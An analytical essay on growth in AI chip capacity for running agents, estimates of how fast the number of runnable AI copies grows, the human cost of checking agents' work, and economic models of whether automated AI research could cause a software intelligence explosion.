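A chip's usefulness for running agents depends heavily on memory and communication between chips, as well as on arithmetic speed. Jason Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, therefore introduced an Inference Performance Index that accounts for all three. According to a Russian news article, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens already in its cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. On this measure, one GB300 equals eight H200s, a much bigger lead than it has in arithmetic speed.

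The index shows that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6× (90% interval: 4.2× to 5.1×) between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6×. Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300. By mid-2026 they made up about half of the world's arithmetic capacity but 73% of its capacity for agents.

These are modelled figures. In a test with Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the output that the index predicted. If real output is half the prediction on every chip, the growth rate doesn't change. But if the software for new chips is less mature than the software for old ones, actual capacity has grown more slowly than 4.6×.

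Epoch AI expects slower growth from here. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. If sales keep growing at 3.3× a year, growth in the total stock will gradually fall to the same rate. The next generation of chips is also a smaller improvement, as Nvidia's VR200 is equivalent to about 2.2 GB300s on the index. After a surge in 2023, the arithmetic capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5× a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

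### The estimate of 25× a year

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse get their 25-fold growth by multiplying a 10× yearly gain in running efficiency by 2.5× growth in computing power.

The 10× figure is a yearly fall in price. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and by March 2025 a better model cost about $0.04, or 500 times less, which is closer to 15× a year. Better chips account for part of the fall in price, so multiplying it by growth in computing power may count those improvements twice.

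One way to avoid this is to use Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of about 3× a year, which removes the effects of better chips and most profit margins from the price of open models. Multiplying it by the other paper's rate of 2.5× gives 7.5× a year, a figure that neither paper gives. After three years, growth of 25× a year gives 37 times as many copies as growth of 7.5× a year.

The 7.5× estimate may be too low. Roodman and Emberson's estimate that prices fall 13× a year covers more tests and includes closed models. Dividing it by 1.49 for better chips leaves 8.7×, and multiplying by 2.5 gives about 22× a year. That is nearly MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure, but it is right only if none of the fall in prices came from thinner profit margins.

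Multiplying Gundlach and colleagues' 3× by the 4.6× growth in agent capacity gives about 14×, but this brings back the double counting. They adjusted for chips' arithmetic per dollar, so if chips improved faster at running agents than at arithmetic, some of their 3× came from hardware. Agent capacity grew about 1.8 times as much as arithmetic capacity, which grew 2.6×. Dividing 3× by 1.8 leaves a software gain of 1.7×, and 1.7 × 4.6 is 7.8×, the same as 3 × 2.6. The two studies cover different periods and kinds of work, so the match is only approximate, but a forecaster has to use the same measure of chips in both factors.

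MacAskill and Moorhouse also defend the 10× with their rule that running costs very roughly halve each time effective training compute doubles. Effective training compute grows by more than 10× a year. This argument doesn't count any inference chips twice, because the extra compute goes into training. But it makes the 10× depend on ever-larger training runs, so the 10× can't apply to a fixed stock of chips.

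The defence also implies a faster fall in running costs than Gundlach and colleagues found. Developers were expanding their training runs quickly in 2024 and 2025, so any saving from larger runs should already show up in those years' prices. If running costs had fallen 10× a year for reasons other than better chips, Gundlach and colleagues should have found a figure near 10×. They found about 3×, and their 90% intervals reach only 6.8× for science and 7.9× for mathematics. The result covers only open models on short tests, so it isn't decisive, but it fits the lower figure better.

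The essay argues that 25× is, if anything, too low. A company can use better training to make its copies smarter instead of running more of them, and a few smarter researchers may achieve more than many ordinary ones. Improvements after the main training run might contribute another factor of 3 a year, for a total of 75×. These arguments concern how much research the copies could do, and don't show that the same computing power can run more of them.

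The lower figure weakens the essay's headline claim more than its conclusion. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI's cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast as humanity's, at about 2,400% a year against 4%. At 7.5× a year, it grows 650% a year, or about 160 times as fast. They estimate, conservatively, that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take 10,000 times as much research effort. Growth of 25× a year would reach that in about 3 years, and growth of 7.5× a year in 4.6 years. On a fixed stock of chips, growth of 3× a year would take more than 8 years, if it lasted that long.

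### Three years from one million copies

Suppose a company's chips can run one million copies of its best model today. The first three rows of the table keep those chips and change only the software. The 1.7× figure comes from the square-root rule, assuming training efficiency improves threefold a year. The other rows also assume that computing power grows 2.5× a year.

| Yearly growth | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
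|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chips, software 1.7× | 1.7 million | 3 million | 5 million |
| Fixed chips, software 3× | 3 million | 9 million | 27 million |
| Fixed chips, software 10× | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
| More computing power only, 2.5× | 2.5 million | 6.3 million | 16 million |
| Computing power 2.5×, software 3× | 7.5 million | 56 million | 420 million |
| Computing power 2.5×, software 10× | 25 million | 625 million | 16 billion |

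The 10× rows show the effect of counting the whole fall in prices as a software gain. This raises the estimate for fixed chips from 27 million copies to a billion. The 3× figure may also be slightly high for this purpose, because it includes savings from shorter answers.

Every number in the table counts copies of today's model. In three years the company will probably want to run a better one, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the best models get several times more expensive to run each year. If the best model in three years needs ten times as much chip time per copy as today's best does now, the original chips could run 27 million copies of today's model or 100,000 of the new one.

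## What deployed systems do with the gains

A company that gets three times as much work out of its chips can run more copies, let each copy reason for longer, move to a larger model or pay for fewer chips. Some of the recent savings have reached customers as lower prices, but the leading companies' spending on chips has kept growing severalfold a year.

An experiment at Anthropic shows how many copies a company can run on one task. An engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2, the company's leading model, to design an operating system from an empty folder. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the model coordinated over 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop. If 1,000 subagents ran the whole time, they worked 192,000 hours in total, or about 92 years of 40-hour weeks.

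### Cheaper AI, larger bills

Epoch AI argued in an early 2025 essay that companies would buy more chips after DeepSeek trained a strong model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable ones. Many commentators had expected them to buy fewer. Efficiency lowers the price of AI work, and the effect on spending depends on how much more work customers then buy. If the price falls to a third, spending falls by a third when customers buy twice as much and rises by two thirds when they buy five times as much.

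The essay gives two reasons to expect higher spending. Better methods make large training runs more worthwhile, because the same money buys a better model. Cheap AI can also replace other things companies pay for, especially labour.

Supporters of this view often cite the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises total consumption. Epoch AI doesn't rely on it, because most studies of modern energy use find that efficiency lowers consumption. The history of computing is a closer precedent. Between 1945 and 2006 the cost of computation fell more than a trillion-fold, yet spending on computers rose from a negligible share of the economy in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000. The share then fell, possibly because most people who wanted a computer already had one.

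AI spending could follow the same path if people run out of useful work for AI to do. In an essay, Epoch AI said this probably won't happen, because AI that could do most jobs would compete for the money that now goes to wages. Wages and other pay make up about 60% of US GDP, about 100 times computing hardware's share when the essay came out.

Spending since then fits the forecast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent more on compute every week in the third quarter of 2026 than the $433 million it spent in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that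 US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share.

These figures show that total spending rose as models became more efficient, but they don't establish the essay's claim that efficiency caused the rise. Without the efficiency gains, more capable models and eager investors might still have pushed spending up, perhaps even faster, because companies would have needed more chips for the same work.

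Rental prices are better evidence of unmet demand. By May 2026, the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year, even though better software was getting more work out of each hour. If customers had already had nearly all the AI they wanted, the extra output would have left chips idle and pushed rental prices down.

OpenAI's own statements about usage support the same conclusion, though they are about interactions and users instead of tokens. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reports that OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, and that six months after people open an account, they use it about 50% more each day than in their first month. The company also says its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped cut serving costs by 20%. If each interaction cost 20% less to serve and nothing else changed,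 an account with 50% more interactions would still cost 20% more to serve. The real increase could be larger, because a request to an agent can use far more tokens than a chat message.

### How much of the world's compute the leading companies use

The companies with the best models, including the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15%, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30%. The other chips run smaller companies' models, open models, and systems that do other jobs, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. A count of copies that assumes every chip runs a frontier model is therefore an estimate of how many copies companies could run, which is far more than they run now.

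The leading AI developers' computing power can grow faster than chip production for a while. OpenAI's has grown about 4× a year, against about 3× for the world in 2025. If the two largest developers started with 20% of the world's compute and kept growing at 4× a year while the total grew at 3×, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five.

After that, they could grow only as fast as the chip supply. Total investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and Epoch AI calculates that supporting 4× growth from then on would require that investment to more than double every year. Software gains would then account for a larger share of any growth in the number of copies.

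### Cost per task with newer models

Gundlach and colleagues found that the best models became much more expensive to run each year up to late 2025. Several models released in autumn 2026 cost less to run than their predecessors. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about two months after GPT-6 Astra. The new model scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

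OpenAI had cut its prices per token by only 20%, so most of the saving must have come from using fewer tokens. At the new prices, cutting the cost to a third would take about 58% fewer tokens, if the mix of input and output stayed the same. But on GDPval v2, OpenAI's own test of longer projects, the new model wrote only 22% fewer. With the price cut, that makes the output about 38% cheaper, much less than the two-thirds saving.

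Time per task has fallen too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a simulated comparison on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in which GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. A copy that finishes in 40 minutes can do nearly twice as many tasks in a day, although it may need more chips while it runs.

The same task therefore doesn't have to get more expensive when users move to a newer model, but it can if they choose the wrong one. In OpenAI's comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting cost about 20 times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra on Agents' Last Exam and scored lower. OpenAI selected the tests and settings, and Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks, so the exact ratio is somewhat doubtful. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, also consider Fable 5.2 expensive and write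 that many tasks don't justify its cost.

Models may have become more capable partly because users spend more on each task. Extra spending can't explain GPT-6.2 Astra's higher score on Agents' Last Exam, since the cost went down. It could explain part of the improvement in everyday use at OpenAI, where spending on agents has risen steeply. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher there used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. That rose to $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. Much of this spending was on running more agents at once, but OpenAI hasn't said how much was spent per task.

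### What OpenAI's agents get done

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) is the fullest record of what running copies accomplish. Between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

The rates differ greatly by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

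| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

The last row matters because growth in the number of copies depends partly on better serving code. It is the weakest item on the list so far, but agents can still contribute with people's help, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when OpenAI cut its serving costs.

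OpenAI cautions that some of the overall improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over. The success rate would rise even with an unchanged model if researchers have learned what agents do well, but the true improvement is larger than it looks if they have started handing over more ambitious tasks. The method of measurement adds some doubt. An earlier OpenAI report from September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), used an AI system to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which are probably harder than average.

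According to the September report, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026. Anthropic uses "led" to mean that the model could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised, and none of the tasks the company measured ran entirely without people.

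By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the company hasn't shown that this produces 3.1 times as much research. By October, agents ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher each day, up from 0.5 in May.

A staff survey allows a crude estimate of what the agents' time is worth. OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. By that answer, six people with agents would be about as useful as ten without. At 5.7 agent-workdays each, the six would run about 34 agent-workdays a day, which would make up for the four missing colleagues. One agent-workday is therefore worth roughly a tenth of a person's workday.

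This is a guess based on a hypothetical question, and the first agent a researcher starts is probably worth far more than the sixteenth. But it gives some idea of how far off a worker count might be if it treats an hour of an agent's time as equal to an hour of a person's.

### Outside the AI companies' research teams

Epoch AI has tested leading models on its own staff's work, judging the results by the standard it expects of employees. When Anson Ho tried to hand his job over to AI in February 2026, it failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a larger attempt in October, with six models and 11 tasks such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the points on the marking scheme.

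That doesn't mean they could do 65% of the job, because an article that meets two thirds of the requirements still needs editing and sometimes has to be rewritten by someone else. Hong repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, and none met the standard (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample, but few other tests use an actual employer's requirements.

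Many workers nevertheless hand some work to AI. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed American adults in July 2026 about ten common tasks (Epoch AI, *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI*, 2026). Twenty per cent said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. The most common such task was analysing data, at 7.1% of workers. The 20% is a share of workers, so AI could still be doing a very small share of all work, and the survey doesn't show that anyone lost a job.

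The workers' reports of time saved are mixed. They said AI saved time in 37% of cases when it helped with part of a task, and in 53% when it did most or all of the task. About one task in six took longer than before. People used 66% of the output with at most minor edits, but only 6% unchanged, so someone nearly always had to read it closely enough to find something to change. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), about a third of those who used AI at work said it cut one or two hours from their tasks.

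### Four copies at 25% are less than one worker

If an agent succeeds a quarter of the time, four copies produce one success on average. Somebody still has to find out which result, if any, is correct, so the four copies are not equivalent to one reliable worker.

Suppose a task takes a person H hours, an agent gets it right with probability p, and checking the result takes c hours. If the agent has failed, the person does the task from scratch. The average human time per task is:

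Human time = c + (1 − p) × H

The agent saves time only if the time spent checking its work (c) is less than its success rate (p) multiplied by the time the task would take a person (H). For a three-hour task, the break-even checking time is 45 minutes at a 25% success rate and about two hours and 22 minutes at 79%.

The table below assumes that checking a result takes half an hour. With four copies, the person checks the results one at a time and stops at the first correct one.

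| Arrangement | Human time per three-hour task |
|---|---|
| No AI | 3.0 hours |
| One copy, 79% success | 1.1 hours |
| One copy, 25% success | 2.75 hours |
| Four copies, 25% success, independent failures | 2.3 hours |
| Four copies, 25% success, the same failures every time | 3.9 hours |
| Four copies, 25% success, independent failures, automatic checking | 0.9 hours |

Even if the copies fail independently, all four fail on 32% of tasks (0.75⁴), and the person has to check 2.7 results on average. Four copies save about 40 minutes on a three-hour task, far less than another worker would.

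The case in the fifth row is worse than using no AI. Copies of one model have the same parameters, so if one copy fails a task, the others may well fail it too. In the extreme case, the model always succeeds on a quarter of the tasks and always fails the rest. The extra copies then add no successes, and on three tasks out of four the person reads four wrong answers before starting work.

Real failures fall between those two rows. OpenAI's success rates range from 79% for one kind of work to 25% for another, so failures cluster in particular kinds of task. Erol and colleagues found that repeated attempts with a majority vote rarely justified their cost, which suggests that copies often share mistakes. Using different models or giving each copy a different approach might help.

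Reviewers can also miss errors. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that work agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. Suppose a reviewer accepts all correct work and catches 90% of the failures. If agents succeed 25% of the time, the reviewer accepts 25 correct results and 7.5 wrong ones out of every 100 attempts, so 23% of the accepted work is wrong. If agents succeed 79% of the time, less than 3% of the accepted work is wrong.

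Giving agents shorter tasks raises the success rate but leaves less time to save. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates from company data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for unclear requests and faulty tools. By the formula, an agent with a 16-minute task saves time only if writing the request and checking the result take less than 13 minutes in total.

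The argument is much weaker where a computer can do the checking. In the last row of the table, four unreliable copies cut the human time by more than two thirds, because the person sees only results that have passed the computer's check. Some software work can be checked this way, for example by testing whether an operating system boots. But a test catches only the faults its author thought of, and a program that never crashes can still produce corrupted output, as NVIDIA's did with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

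## Models of automated AI research and its limits

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed less than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, so nobody has yet seen what happens when AI does all the research. Forecasters therefore use mathematical models, most of which contain a feedback loop. Once AI can do an AI researcher's whole job, more efficient AI models let a company run more automated researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find further efficiency gains.

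Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine this loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They define a software intelligence explosion as progress that keeps accelerating even though the number of chips stays the same. Each gain adds AI researchers, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the next gain takes more work. Progress accelerates only if the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

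### Speeding up and slowing down

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows because each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, while the number of researchers only doubles.

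If the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, each a quarter shorter than the one before. An endless series of such doublings would take only eight months in total, so the formula gives infinite efficiency at that point. In reality, progress would run into some limit first.

The returns to research, r, are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes models four times as efficient. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, and twice as many researchers share it, so:

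Length of next doubling = length of last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

The multiplier is above 1 when r is below 1, and below 1 when r is above 1. In the example with papers, r is 0.63 in the slowing case and 1.71 in the accelerating one. In the table, the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Length of the first five doublings, in days | Time to a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 300 days |
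| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 days |
| 1.2 | 30, 27, 24, 22, 19 | 122 days |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 | 74 days |

Even with r at 0.7, efficiency rises 32-fold in less than a year, but this depends heavily on the starting pace. Eth and Davidson think efficiency currently doubles about every six months, and guess that full automation would cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling still took six months, the 32-fold gain in the top row would take almost five years.

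### Estimating r from past research

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast efficiency and research effort have grown. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson cite a median efficiency gain of 28% a year on large problems. Employment in programming and the number of computer science degrees in the United States grew about 7% a year, and the ratio of the two rates gives an r of about 4. Eth and Davidson advise particular caution about this figure because those jobs and degrees are a crude measure of research on algorithms.

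Epoch AI had produced more careful estimates for several narrower fields:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% interval: 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning from less data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |

Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these numbers leave out. Gains from post-training and faster serving multiply gains from better training, so including them might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities might double it again. This brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power for experiments. These adjustments are guesses, and each is large enough to move r across 1.

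The image recognition estimate also measures training efficiency, while the number of copies depends on running efficiency. The square-root rule turns an r of 1.4 for training into 0.7 for the number of copies, so the loop slows down. Eth and Davidson acknowledge the mismatch but point out that a company can also use training gains to make its AI researchers more capable.

A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives evidence for two quite different rates at which training compute can replace running compute. In a simple board game, ten times as much training compute replaced about 15 times as much running compute. For language models that developers shrink to make them cheaper, the footnote derives the square-root rule. The essay uses roughly the board game's rate for its forecast, although the language models are closer to what it is forecasting.

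Counting copies can also mislead because it ignores how capable each copy is. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill note that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would probably have little effect on the world. A smarter researcher might be worth many ordinary ones, but there is very little data on how many.

### Simulating the first year

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turn the loop into a simulation. It begins when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. The company's computing power stays constant from then on. Software quality S improves according to:

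dS/dt ∝ (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ × S^(1−β)

L is the research labour AI supplies, which grows in proportion to S. C is the compute for experiments, which stays fixed, and α is the weight of labour relative to compute. When λ is below 1, doubling the research inputs less than doubles the pace of progress, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. In this model, r = λα/β.

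The results depend on three uncertain numbers:

- Full automation at first makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster than it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
- r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Efficiency can improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches a limit, and r falls steadily towards zero along the way.

The simulation draws each number at random from its range, uniformly on a log scale. On that scale, about 58% of the range for r lies above 1, so the paper's 60% chance that progress accelerates follows from the choice of range.

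| Progress, in years at the recent pace | Chance it takes a year or less | Chance it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

A year of progress here counts both better software and more compute. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to each, so with fixed compute, three years of progress requires six years' worth of software improvements. At the median starting speed of 8×, those would take less than a year even if progress never accelerated further. The top row therefore depends heavily on the initial speed-up, which comes from surveys of researchers, a simple model and a list of things automated researchers might do.

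Their forecast is more cautious than the scenario in *AI 2027*. They roughly estimate a 20% chance that progress would be faster than that scenario's median forecast. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. The same caution seems right to me for the table, whose rows are useful for comparing assumptions but much less useful as probabilities.

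### Faster progress or larger training runs

The estimates of r assume that training efficiency improved about 3× a year. Ho wrote for Epoch AI in February 2026 that his newer guess of 10× would raise r several-fold. If research effort grew at the same rate either way, r would about double, because it depends on how many times efficiency doubles, and a tenfold gain contains about 2.1 times as many doublings as a threefold gain. Ho adds that progress may have reached 10× a year only recently, in which case r would rise by less.

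He also gives a reason to lower r. Some innovations save more compute in larger training runs, so part of the measured progress may have come from scaling up a few old ideas. In the models, that part is counted as the result of researchers' work. With a fixed stock of chips, training runs would stop growing and these gains would end, however many AI researchers the company had.

Automated researchers might get around the problem by finding methods that work much better at the existing scale. Ho suspects such methods are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already. Better data might be an easier route, because AI can filter text, check answers and build practice problems for other models. Ho considers an explosion less likely than he did before reviewing the evidence, but he still sees roughly a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

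### Researchers without more chips

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to think of them. Ho and Whitfill estimate how much this matters from OpenAI's growth since late 2022. Its spending on compute grew about 3.7× a year and its staff about 2.3×. They give compute a weight of about two thirds, based on its share of research spending. In natural logarithms, with training efficiency growing 3× a year, the calculation is:

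r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is the return when labour and compute grow together. If only labour grows, only its one-third weight counts, so r falls to about 0.32. If efficiency improves 10× a year instead of 3×, that rises to about 0.67. For r to reach 1, efficiency would have to improve roughly 32× a year, which is within Ho's range of 2× to 50× but far above his best guess.

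The formula behind this cut, known as Cobb-Douglas, still lets enough extra labour make up for any shortage of compute. Economists also use a more general formula that includes a number called ρ. When ρ is zero, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. When ρ is below zero, a shortage of one input caps progress however much of the other is added, and the cap gets lower as ρ falls. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that with ρ at −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. If the two inputs have equal weights, the maximum speed-up is 0.5^(1/ρ), which is 32× when ρ is −0.2 and 2× when ρ is −1.

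Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, which counts all research compute, labour and compute substitute for each other. In the other, which assumes that useful experiments must be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, a shortage of either input strongly limits what the other can contribute.

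The size of the experiments matters because efficiency gains let researchers train a model of a given capability with less compute. If they can learn what they need from a model as good as GPT-3, a tenfold gain lets them run ten times as many experiments on the same chips. But if every experiment has to use as much compute as the largest training run, the number of experiments stays the same. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale.

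Eth and Davidson reply that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from training runs that used less than a thousandth as much compute. Abundant AI labour could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, choose more informative tests and stop them as soon as the answer is clear. Some improvements, such as better tools and instructions for an existing model, need few large experiments. These are good reasons to expect more output from each chip, but they don't show that the improvement would continue through many doublings.

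Training takes time as well as chips. If each generation of AI researchers takes months to train, each cycle of AI improving AI takes at least that long. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, for example, they could cut training time to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an explosion more than prevent one. The main conclusion of Davidson and Houlden's simulations also holds when they include retraining.

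*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader model without the assumption of fixed resources. It includes research in other industries and lets higher economic output pay for more research. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity, or infinite growth in finite time, within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. But because growing output pays for part of the research, the simulation can't show what software alone could do on today's chips.

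### Dividing work among millions of copies

Even with enough chips, a million AI researchers may not have a million useful things to work on at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) starts from the observation that two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that discover the same algorithm produce only one useful discovery.

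Davidson and Houlden's λ accounts for some duplicated work, but it doesn't limit how fast progress can get. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as much research input makes progress ten times faster, and a million times as much makes it a thousand times faster. With enough researchers, the formula would allow years of progress in ten minutes. Trammell considers this implausible, because some experiments can't begin until others have finished, and researchers need to share results and avoid repeating each other's work.

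His model therefore adds "parallelization technology", the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at the same time. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents is an example. The amount of effective research equals the research inputs available or the amount this technology can put to use, whichever is smaller.

Suppose a company has 1 million AI researchers and tools that can coordinate 4 million. The number of researchers grows fourfold a year, while the coordination limit doubles. After two years both reach 16 million. A year later the company has 64 million researchers but can use only 32 million, and from then on the number it can use grows only as fast as coordination improves.

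Whether the loop still explodes depends on how quickly that limit rises:

| Growth of the coordination limit | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs | The usual models still apply |
| Slower than research inputs, but faster than technology overall | An explosion still occurs, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Growth may be faster than today, but it doesn't keep accelerating |

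In Trammell's model, an r below 1 would still rule out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict one. Past data can't easily show whether an explosion would happen in that case, because he thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them.

Automated researchers have some advantages over people when they collaborate. New copies can start with everything the others know, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But copies of one model tend to have the same biases and may all pursue the same bad idea. He thinks developers could eventually make teams of automated researchers more varied than human teams, but says they are much less varied today.

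### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill argue that more statistics on past research won't settle these disagreements. Counts of papers miss ideas that language researchers borrow from other fields, and counts of a company's staff miss work done at universities. They propose experiments instead:

- Retrain models with different combinations of methods and data to see how much progress comes from data.
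- Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many improvements they find.
- Test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

The Dwarkesh Podcast experiment is close to the first proposal. It found that newer data saved more compute than newer recipes in small models. The implications for the loop are unclear. Ho and Whitfill would take a large role for data as evidence against an explosion, but they also note that AI could help produce better data.

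Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of agents the same problem, such as training a NanoGPT model more efficiently, for a fixed period. Researchers could then see at what team size extra agents mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. Fixing the period helps separate the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

No results from randomised compute budgets or from Trammell's test seem to be public. When Trammell proposed the test in July 2026, he wrote that the key quantity had "barely been studied". Tests of methods at the largest scale would be the hardest to arrange, since only a few companies have enough chips. One reader of Ho and Whitfill's essay doubts that such experiments would add much to existing research, and would rather study what stops AI from doing the necessary tasks, such as difficulty learning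 continuously.

### The brain as a yardstick

If the loop took off, it would continue only until software approached its limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the human brain to estimate how far away those limits might be. By one estimate, a brain performs the equivalent of about 10²⁴ FLOP while a person learns and grows up. In early 2025, they extrapolated that GPT-6 would take about 10²⁹ FLOP to train. If GPT-6 were as capable as a person, it would have needed 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does.

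Both numbers are rough. The second is Davidson and Houlden's assumption that the first fully automated AI researcher, which did not yet exist, would take 10²⁸ FLOP to train, and it makes the gap 10,000×. The comparison also counts only learning within one lifetime. A child starts with a brain that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years, while a model starts from random numbers, so some of the gap may be impossible to close without a comparable head start.

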